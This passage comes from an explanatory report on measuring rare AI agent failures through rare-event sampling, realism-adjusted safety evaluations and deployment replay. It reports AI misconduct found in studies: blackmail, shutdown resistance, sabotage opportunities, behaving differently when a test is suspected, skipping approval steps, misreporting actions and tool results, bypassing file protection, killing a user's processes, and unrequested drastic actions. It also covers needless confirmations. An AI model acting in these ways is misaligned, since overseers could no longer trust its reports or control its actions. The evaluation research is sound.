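Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. This takes 30,000 partial runs, and in the ideal case the standard error is about 17% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 34 million complete runs to be as precise. In practice the error would be larger, because restarts from the same saved run share a history. If all 100 runs that lost a second copy came from the same two or three earlier runs, the final fraction would be poor evidence about runs that reached that point in other ways.

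Splitting is more practical for agents than importance sampling on a model's choices, because the developer only has to be able to save a run and restart it from the saved point. Importance sampling requires the probability of every token under two models, which most companies that rent a model can't get.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to very small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a particular token became the model's first choice, an event with probabilities from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. The models always chose the most likely token, so all the rarity came from the random input text. The researchers measured progress by the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token, which gives splitting a clear series of levels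 as it shrinks towards zero.

They worked with activations, the numbers inside the network just before its final output, instead of searching for input texts directly. Activations can change gradually, while a text can only change one token at a time. But they had to assume how activations are distributed, and their estimates were wrong wherever that assumption was wrong. Some of their worst underestimates came from wrong assumptions about the distribution.

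Parulekar and Liu found that their estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the strongest competing method, which tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the competing method did better, so a developer deciding whether to release an agent might reasonably prefer it. Older methods that used importance sampling on the input text often returned zero for the rarest events, which is the worst possible error for a release decision.

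### Weighted ensembles

Ordinary splitting discards the runs that don't reach the next level. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps some of them. The method comes from physics simulations and works on a fixed number of partly written texts, called walkers, each with a share of the total probability.

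Suppose 100 walkers start with a weight of 0.01 each. At the first checkpoint, 98 look ordinary and 2 look as if they might turn harmful, so the software puts them in two bins. It then randomly drops ordinary walkers until 50 remain and copies the suspicious ones until there are 50. The total weight in each bin stays the same, so each ordinary walker now has a weight of 0.98 ÷ 50 = 0.0196, and each suspicious one 0.02 ÷ 50 = 0.0004. If 5 of the suspicious walkers and none of the ordinary ones finish as harmful texts, the estimated probability of a harmful text is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. In practice there are many checkpoints and more bins.

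The estimate is right on average no matter how the walkers are sorted, but sorting them badly makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues showed this with TinyStories-33M, a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, using one prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts.

| How the walkers were sorted | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
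| By the toxicity of the text so far | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity | 1.01–2.16 |

Sorting by toxicity alone was worse than not sorting at all, probably because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its first few words. The model's internal activations were more informative at that stage, but even the best version only doubled the efficiency.

The researchers judged accuracy against a reference value from about a million ordinary samples. Only about 13 of those samples were toxic stories, so the reference value has a standard error of about 28%. Differences of a few percentage points between the methods' errors therefore mean little.

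Liu and colleagues also estimated how often two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, comply with harmful requests. In three categories of request for Llama, the best weighted ensemble's estimates differed from the reference by 14–26%, while those from two methods based on importance sampling differed by 31–129%. But Llama complied between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time, often enough that a few thousand ordinary samples would have measured most of these rates adequately.

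Another advantage of weighted ensembles is that their samples can still give fairly accurate estimates if a developer later changes the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues ran each method with a strict threshold for toxicity, then reused the samples to estimate failure rates at looser ones. At the loosest threshold, the importance-sampling methods estimated less than half the true rate, because they had concentrated on texts that met the old definition. The weighted ensembles were off by 1–14%. A developer of a server agent might similarly decide, after the test, to count a six-hour delay in restoring data as a failure.

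### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Another approach estimates the rarest failures without sampling them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each of several hundred queries is to produce a harmful answer, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest among many thousands of queries. This accounts for both sources of rarity, the variation between queries and the variation between answers to the same query.

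For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They converted it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ln(share of queries with a higher score) = *a* × score + *b*

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives reason to expect a straight line at the high end. The developer extends the line to shares as small as 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release.

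For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If this trend continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000, giving elicitation probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A model that seemed almost perfectly safe in the test would then give a harmful answer to the worst of 100,000 queries about once in 60 attempts.

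Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The main measure was the probability that the model being tested would write one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly even when it is tiny. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

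They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown, under up to 90,000 different sets of instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one. These are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Multiple-choice answers are also much easier to measure than an agent's actions, and may not predict them.

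For the server agent, each staged emergency would replace a query. The developer could restart the agent many times in each of 1,000 different emergencies, find the ten in which it failed most often, and use their failure rates to forecast the rate in the worst of the 7,300 emergencies that the fleet will meet in a year. That is a modest extrapolation, but if the agent fails 1 time in 10,000 in a given emergency, the developer would need tens of thousands of restarts to measure the rate for that emergency alone.

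The forecast also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study cases where this assumption fails. For example, a forecast based on tests of ten kinds of disk failure can't predict how the agent will handle an empty backup, even if the line fits the test results well.

### What agents would need

No study described here has estimated the failure rate of an agent that uses tools over a long run.

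| Study | Source of rarity | Largest system tested | Rare event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, Sun and colleagues | Behaviour of other drivers | Real car with virtual traffic | Crash |
| *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* | Model's own choices | 2.6 billion parameters | Chosen words, or profanity |
| Parulekar and Liu | Random input text | Four layers | One chosen token |
| Liu and colleagues | Model's own choices | 8 billion parameters | Toxic story or harmful answer |
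| Jones and colleagues | Queries and model's choices | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful sentence or quiz answer |

To use these methods on an agent, a developer would first need a simulator that reliably reproduces how often different situations occur. If empty backups are ten times as common in deployment as in the simulator, the estimate for that kind of failure will be ten times too low, and more runs will make it more precise without correcting it. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* that a driving simulator has to reproduce how often dangerous situations occur as well as what they look like, and that this remains a hard problem. In their driving tests, Feng, Sun and colleagues modelled traffic and road layouts but not the weather.

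Testers of self-driving cars can draw on recordings of millions of miles. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest study of recorded driving to select a set of test cases that is representative but also covers high-risk situations. The nearest equivalent for a server agent would be a company's incident records, which a developer could also use to reweight a test set by type of situation. But these records mostly describe problems that somebody noticed, so a fault like the empty backups may be missing.

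The developer would also need a definition of failure that software can check reliably. "The last good copy of the data no longer exists" is suitable, because a program can look for the copy. "The agent was careless" is less suitable, because a language model would have to read the trajectory and judge it. If the model wrongly flags 1 safe run in 1,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in a million, there will be about 1,000 false reports for every real failure. Making failures more common in the test helps only partly, because a wrongly flagged ordinary run can have a much larger weight in the estimate than a real failure.

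Splitting and altered model weights also depend on a signal that the run is getting closer to failure. The number of surviving copies is a good signal if the agent deletes them one by one. If it deletes all three with a single command, the run goes directly from safe to failed, with no intermediate point at which to copy the run. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a splitting method for harmful requests among a large population of mostly harmless users, also found no natural measure of progress, and instead learns one from the activations of an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier.

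*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* suggests basing the signal on a step that the failure requires. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could be the probability that it writes a delete command. Many runs with that command will be harmless, which wastes some samples but doesn't otherwise hurt the estimate. A signal that leaves out a route to failure is worse because the altered model may then almost never take that route, and the estimate will usually be too low. For example, if the developer raised the probability of delete commands, the test could miss an agent that destroys the data by overwriting it.

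## Do evaluations contain too many dramatic situations?

In many published tests, nearly every case is a crisis, a temptation or an attack, while most of an agent's real work is uneventful. A developer who stages emergencies can weight the results to account for this unrealistic mix, but the results of these tests are unweighted. They are an efficient way to find failures, but they can exaggerate how often failures happen and hide an agent's tendency to overreact. Models may also recognise that they are being tested because the situations are so dramatic.

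### How test content differs from real use

Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that its models made while working in customers' systems. Claude read each call and its context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and judged whether the action could be undone. Sending an email to a customer, for example, counted as irreversible.

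The estimate is rough. Anthropic couldn't link the calls into complete runs, so Claude might see an agent delete a folder but not whether a backup existed. The researchers also couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy constraints. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and agents that make many calls, such as coding agents, dominate it. Some of the calls came from tests. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups of actions were security evaluations, so dangerous actions may be rarer in real work than in the sample.

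Irreversible actions are also different from critical moments. At a rate of 0.8%, the server agent would take 16 irreversible actions a day, or 800 for every emergency, and most would be harmless, such as sending a status report. When a disk is failing, the agent can lose the data by doing nothing, without taking any irreversible action. In Anthropic's data, irreversible actions are a small part of agents' work, but that share can't be used as the base rate of emergencies.

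For chatbots, Kaur compared tests with real use more directly, using prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, and 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots in ordinary use. Kaur measured similarity both by shared words and by meaning. The test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real messages.

Part of this gap is unsurprising, because ordinary messages cover so many subjects that they may not resemble one another much either. Kaur points out that the prompts could also differ greatly from everyday chat and still resemble what attackers write, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

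Tests of agents can be just as one-sided. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines seven industries with five kinds of threat, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of access to data, to create 35 workplace scenarios. Every scenario also gives the agent an opportunity for misconduct. The agent has two or three easy tasks, but the researchers don't score them because they are only studying its response to the threat.

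Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, with features such as conflicting instructions and users who keep pushing. They argue that a test of a model's values needs situations in which good behaviour has a downside, such as disappointing a user. When people rated 100 of the scenarios for realism, plausibility got the lowest of the five average ratings, 3.86 out of 5. Petrova and Burden explain that some scenarios are deliberate attacks, included to test the models' limits and not to represent typical use.

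A scenario with a perfect plausibility rating may still be rare. A failing disk is plausible, but the server agent faces an emergency only once in 100,000 actions.

### Mistaking a test score for a failure rate

The lowest-ranked model in Petrova and Burden's test, Mistral Large 3, passed 42.8% of the scenarios. The researchers chose situations that put models under pressure, so this result doesn't mean that the model misbehaves in more than half of ordinary conversations.

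The server agent shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose a developer tests it on 1,000 separate decisions, half of them emergencies. The agent mishandles 2% of the emergencies and handles every routine decision correctly, so it fails in 1% of cases. Anyone who applied that rate to 2,000 actions a day would predict 20 failures a day. The true rate is one failure every 2,500 days, which is 50,000 times lower.

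A test made only of emergencies can also make an agent look safer than it is, because the test misses failures during routine work, such as deleting the wrong folder.

### How a crisis-heavy test hides false alarms

Suppose the server agent responds to 98% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on one routine action in 1,000. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, *b*:

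correct share = (*b* × hit rate) ÷ (*b* × hit rate + (1 − *b*) × false-alarm rate)

If half of the test cases are emergencies, 99.9% of the agent's alarms are correct. In deployment, where *b* is 1 in 100,000, only about 1% of the same agent's alarms are correct, because it has 100,000 times as many chances to raise a false alarm as to detect a real emergency.

| False alarms per routine action | Correct alarms when half the cases are emergencies | Correct alarms in deployment |
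|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 49% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9999% | 91% |

The test barely distinguishes an agent that operators would ignore from one they could trust. With 500 routine cases, an agent that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 actions has a 61% chance of raising none. A developer who uses such a test to choose between agents may pick the most alarmist one, because it catches more emergencies and loses almost no points on the routine cases.

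The remedy is to include far more routine work. By the rule of three, 300,000 independent routine actions without a false alarm would show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000. The staged test of the server agent includes 1.6 million actions in runs without an emergency, which is enough even if many of them are not fully independent.

Some tests do penalise overreaction. XSTest, one of eight sets of prompts that Kaur reviewed, includes 250 safe requests to check whether a chatbot refuses them.

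Dramatic scenarios may also provoke overreaction. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour in standard safety tests consisted of drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The model did this when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and could not reach a human. In more realistic versions of the tests, these conditions no longer occurred together, and the model raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. By comparison, 73% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample of real use appeared to have some human involvement, although Anthropic considers this an overestimate.

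### How drama can reveal a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two causes. Environment-driven awareness comes from details that look fake, such as a convenient tool that no real company would have. Task-driven awareness comes from what the model has to do, so a model may suspect a test because the stakes are unusually high, even if every detail is convincing.

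The researchers gave four models the role of research assistant at an AI company and opportunities to sabotage safety research. They used Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of tool calls. To make the environment more convincing, they copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, a real coding agent.

The researchers then separated the two causes by taking coding tasks that the Institute's own staff had given to Claude Code and rerunning them in the simulation, so that only the environment was artificial. When they showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

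The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests, even though they used the same environment. The models often explained that these situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real coding work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason first. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

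Oversampling emergencies makes this kind of suspicion reasonable. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the decisions an agent faces is part of a test, and that half of the test decisions are emergencies. Since only 1 in 100,000 real decisions is an emergency, an agent that faces one has a 98% chance of being in a test. With one emergency for every 850 actions, as in the staged test of the server agent, that chance falls to about 11%. Long quiet stretches therefore make a test harder to recognise, and they also supply the history that a short test lacks.

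Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven awareness doesn't always invalidate a test. If the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, the test still represents its behaviour. For example, an agent that mistakes a real disk failure for an exercise could lose the data, and a developer would want to know that. The test misrepresents the model's behaviour when the model is suspicious only during the test.

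Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a study of harmful choices by agents in fictional companies, Claude had to assess whether it was in a test before it acted. It misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. The belief may not have caused the difference, since the same details of a run may have influenced both the belief and the behavior. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations*, cites Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) for the opposite effect, with models complying more readily with harmful requests when there seemed to be no real consequences.

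The absence of misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret when a model can recognise the test. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but they warn that a model might commit sabotage only when it was confident nobody would catch it.

### Correcting for the mix of situations

Despite these problems, developers need to oversample emergencies, because waiting for them to occur naturally takes far too long. Oversampling also lets developers concentrate a fixed number of runs on the situations where the failure rate is most uncertain.

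If the developer knows how often each situation really occurs, the correction is simple:

overall failure rate = sum of (real share of each situation × failure rate in that situation)

This applies the principle of importance sampling to whole categories of situations. In the following example, the server agent mishandles 1% of expected emergencies, such as a failing disk, and 6% of unexpected ones, such as empty backups. It also has a 1 in 10 million chance of deleting the wrong folder during a routine action.

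| Situation | Share of test cases | Real share of actions | Failure rate | Failures per 10 million real actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected emergency | 25% | 0.8 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Unexpected emergency | 25% | 0.2 in 100,000 | 6% | 1.2 |
| Routine action | 50% | 99,999 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.0 |

The agent fails in 1.75% of test cases, but the corrected rate is 3 in 10 million actions. A fleet of 1,000 agents would have 219 failures a year, 146 in emergencies and 73 during routine work. An ordinary test could not measure the routine failure rate, so the developer would have to estimate it with rare-event methods.

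The correction also helps to plan the test. To estimate the failure rate in emergencies as precisely as possible, the developer should divide the runs in proportion to:

real share × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate))

In this example, unexpected emergencies make up a fifth of real emergencies but should get 37% of the runs. The developer won't know the exact failure rates before the full test, but can use rough rates from a pilot test for this calculation.

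### When the real shares are unknown

Unexpected emergencies are the hardest to count because nobody was looking for them, and more test runs would not reduce the uncertainty about how common they are. If they make up 5% of emergencies instead of 20%, the agent mishandles 1.25% of all emergencies, and the fleet has about 91 such failures a year. If they make up half, the agent mishandles 3.5%, and the fleet has about 256 failures a year.

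A developer who doesn't know what share of emergencies each situation makes up can still report the failure rate for each one. The overall rate for emergencies must lie between the lowest and highest of these rates, here 73 and 438 failures a year. This range is more useful than a single average weighted by how often each situation appears in the test.

The range is valid only if the list of situations is complete. Kaur shows that a test without failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the developer assumes some connection between the test cases and real use. All the failures might occur in a situation that is common in deployment and almost absent from the test. Usage data may not reveal the missing situations either. Anthropic's analysis leaves out groups of actions that come from too few customers or tool calls, so a rare kind of emergency might never appear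 in it.

The correction also assumes that the agent handles each situation equally well in the test and in deployment. This assumption can fail because of evaluation awareness, or because emergencies are rarer in deployment. People in Wolfe's baggage experiment missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare, so reweighting results from a test with many targets would have predicted too few misses. If an agent's behaviour depends on how many emergencies it has recently seen, the test has to reproduce that history.

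### Weighing misses against false alarms

A corrected failure rate still treats every failure as equally bad. To compare agents that make different kinds of mistake, a developer can calculate the expected cost per action:

expected cost = *b* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *b*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a false alarm costs $20 of an operator's time. Agent A is quick to raise the alarm, while agent B needs more evidence.

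| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 2% | 5% |
| False alarms per routine action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Misses in a test with 500 emergencies | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms between two real emergencies, on average | 100 | 5 |
| Cost per 100,000 actions if a miss costs $50,000 | $3,000 | $2,600 |
| Cost per 100,000 actions if a miss costs $500,000 | $12,000 | $25,100 |

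A test made up mostly of crises would always favour agent A, because it misses fewer than half as many emergencies as the other agent. In deployment, agent A is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about $63,000.

The formula leaves out how operators react to false alarms. If 100 false alarms between emergencies led operators to ignore half of all alerts, they would act on agent A's warnings in only 49% of emergencies. Agent B would then be better even when a miss costs $500,000, as long as operators kept reading its few alerts. A developer should therefore estimate how often people act on alerts, as well as how often the agent sends them.

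### The dispute over contrived scenarios

The best-known criticism of dramatic tests is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on whether AI models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to use signs appropriately, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

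Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers can prompt AI models in a similar way by how they design a scenario. Their main example is Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which a model found out about an employee's affair and could use it to protect its goal. The scenario put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways to achieve the goal. They accept that such experiments show models can behave unethically, but say the results reveal little about how often they would do so in less contrived situations.

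Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the lack of control conditions. If a model hesitates between two conflicting instructions, one of which is to shut down, a researcher may report that it resists shutdown. They suggest repeating such a test with harmless instructions, such as recommending one dessert after learning that another is better. If the model hesitates just as often, it is probably confused by the conflict and not trying to preserve itself.

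Researchers who define misconduct loosely can also count ordinary mistakes as misconduct. In one chess experiment, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although these could have been bad moves.

Evaluators reply that they design these scenarios as stress tests. Anthropic's study reported no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a Washington think tank's guide for policymakers, explains that these tests do not represent ordinary interactions. In a follow-up on newer models, Anthropic says its case studies are meant to give concrete examples of abstract risks, such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change.

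This defence justifies running the tests, but anyone who uses it also concedes the main point about frequency. One reproducible case of blackmail proves that a model's safety training can fail, but nobody can derive a real-world failure rate from it without knowing how often similar situations occur.

*AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* disputes the assumption that real use is calm. Its main example is a popular technique in which a program repeatedly sends a coding agent the same prompt, with instructions to continue until every requirement is met. People often leave it running overnight without supervision. Real systems also malfunction. The post reports that, in some configurations, Gemini models got stuck in repetitive reasoning in 3–5% of simultaneous requests.

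The post also describes how Claude Opus 4.6, during ordinary work inside Anthropic, thought a process it had started was broken and stopped every process belonging to the user instead of just that one. This is close to the kind of mistake the server agent could make, and it happened without any threat or ethical dilemma. These examples show that extreme conditions exist outside tests, but apart from the figure for Gemini, they don't show how common they are. The author says the argument is more relevant to accidents than to models that pursue goals of their own.

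Better controls would resolve part of this dispute. Souly and colleagues ran some scenarios with and without the threat that the research would replace the model. Removing the threat did not change the models' overall refusal rate, but the purpose of the research affected it a great deal. For the server agent, a developer could stage the same disk failure with and without an urgent message from a manager. If the agent fails only with the message, the developer needs to know how often managers send such messages.

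### Attempts at greater realism

In 2026, researchers tried to make their tests look more realistic to AI models and measured how well they succeeded. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the realism win rate, which is how often a model shown one test transcript and one real transcript picks the test as more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean the model cannot tell them apart.

They tried to raise this rate by having the auditor revise everything it was about to say or do in the test. The auditor writes four versions of its next step. It rewrites each version twice, each time after a copy of the model being tested has criticised it. The copy then compares the rewritten versions in pairs until one is left.

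| Realism win rate | Standard test | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models could still usually identify the test. In a separate experiment with coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the models inside real coding agents' software. This raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

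These rates measure how well a model can identify a test when asked, not whether it would suspect one while working. Summerfield and colleagues object to equating the two. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard a model's ability to identify tests when asked as close to an upper limit on evaluation awareness, and unprompted mentions of a test as a lower limit.

Revising the tests to make them more realistic also moved them away from the behaviour they were supposed to examine. Longer tests that used a similar amount of computing power found more misconduct but were less realistic.

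The realistic tests also revealed different problems. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work, sometimes after identifying the harm in its reasoning. In long tasks, Opus 4.8 more often skipped approval steps or reported actions it had not taken. These failures resemble the server agent's critical moments more than blackmail does. A dangerous deletion is likely to look like a routine cleanup job, so a test made up of obvious crises could miss an agent that would approve it.

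In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) instead started with 100 public recordings of people using coding agents for real work. They cut each recording at a natural point and had an auditor continue it. In one continuation, the agent has to change a file that turns out to be write-protected. In another, the user only asks questions, and the test checks whether the agent changes something anyway.

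A judge model compared a sample of these tests with other real sessions. The tests won on realism 42% of the time, almost the same as the 43% for the original recordings. Tests of the same situations that the auditor invented from scratch won only 29% of the time, so using real history made the tests more realistic. In 900 tests of three models, no model stated outright that it was being tested. Five transcripts contained signs that the model was unsure whether it was being tested, as did one of the 100 original recordings.

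Even in these undramatic situations, agents overstepped in between 1% and 94% of tests, depending on the situation and the model. An average over the three situations would therefore depend heavily on how many of each the researchers included. When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against bypassing file protection, two of the models stopped bypassing it entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued.

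The realism comparison covers only ten of the recordings, and the auditor and agent had at most three exchanges after the cut. None of the situations was an emergency, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real history would make a sudden disk failure equally convincing.

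## Can tests be drawn from real deployments?

Recordings of real work made Lim and Neo's tests more convincing. A large random sample of recordings also shows how often each situation occurs, which a developer would otherwise have to guess. Incident records contain failures that no test designer had thought of. Both describe the past, so the developer also has to compare them with what a new agent does once people start using it.

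### Replaying past conversations

In deployment simulation, a developer replays real past usage with a new model to predict how it will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. Pick a user's message in each.
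2. Delete everything after that message and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and add them to the list of known kinds.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each kind on the list. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

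The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others involve deceiving the user, such as inventing a tool's result. They excluded business customers, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply only to other uses of ChatGPT.

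Replayed conversations also rarely look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest prediction is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, which replays conversations, with "challenging prompts", which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content and three changes of model, and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replayed conversations gave the right direction in 12 of those cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

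Part of this gap comes from one category, extremist content. No model produced it in response to the challenging prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction, which accounts for three of their six errors. Without that category, the replayed conversations gave the right prediction in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

Replaying conversations also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

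| Kind of misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change, but a developer who assumes that none will gets no warning of new problems.

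The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed any error from changes in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so they must have come from the simulation. They suspect that the software generating the test replies differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

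The researchers first recorded their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the model's release. In April, before looking at the results, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts. They later corrected two mistakes in the comparison methods. The forecasts did not clearly beat the assumption of no change at any of these stages.

Outside auditors can't usually see a company's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones. They caution that public records of agents' work would need separate checks.

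### Why crises are harder to replay

A random sample contains few rare events. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They could be confident of seeing it that often only if its true rate was about 1 in 35,000 conversations or higher.

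A random sample of 700,000 actions from the server agents' logs would contain only about seven emergencies and most likely no failures, so it would be better to select the emergencies deliberately. A fleet of 1,000 agents meets 7,300 emergencies a year. If somebody has marked them in the logs, the developer could replay each one once, which would produce about 146 failures at the 2% rate, and then weight the result by how often emergencies occur. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions. But it works only for emergencies that somebody noticed, and nobody may have noticed the empty backups.

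Replaying a single reply is also less informative for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot's harmful answer is often complete in one reply, and Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several. But if the server agent reads a disk warning and then runs another routine check, it may have missed the warning, or it may return to it two actions later. The developer has to let the run continue to find out. The developer also has no obvious place to start the replay, since the server agent may work for weeks without receiving a message from a user.

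The history before the cut also comes from the old model. The new agent would have written different notes and might have picked up different habits, so replaying the last step of a seven-week run can't show how it would behave after seven weeks of its own work.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next action depends on what its tools return. If a developer lets an unreleased agent act on live servers, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the result of each tool call.

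They tried this on about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid the agent's last turn. The simulator had four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same command and reproduce temporary faults;
- a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection;
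- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the real and simulated versions of each turn and had to pick the real one. Without the four kinds of help, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid its own work, it also misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones.

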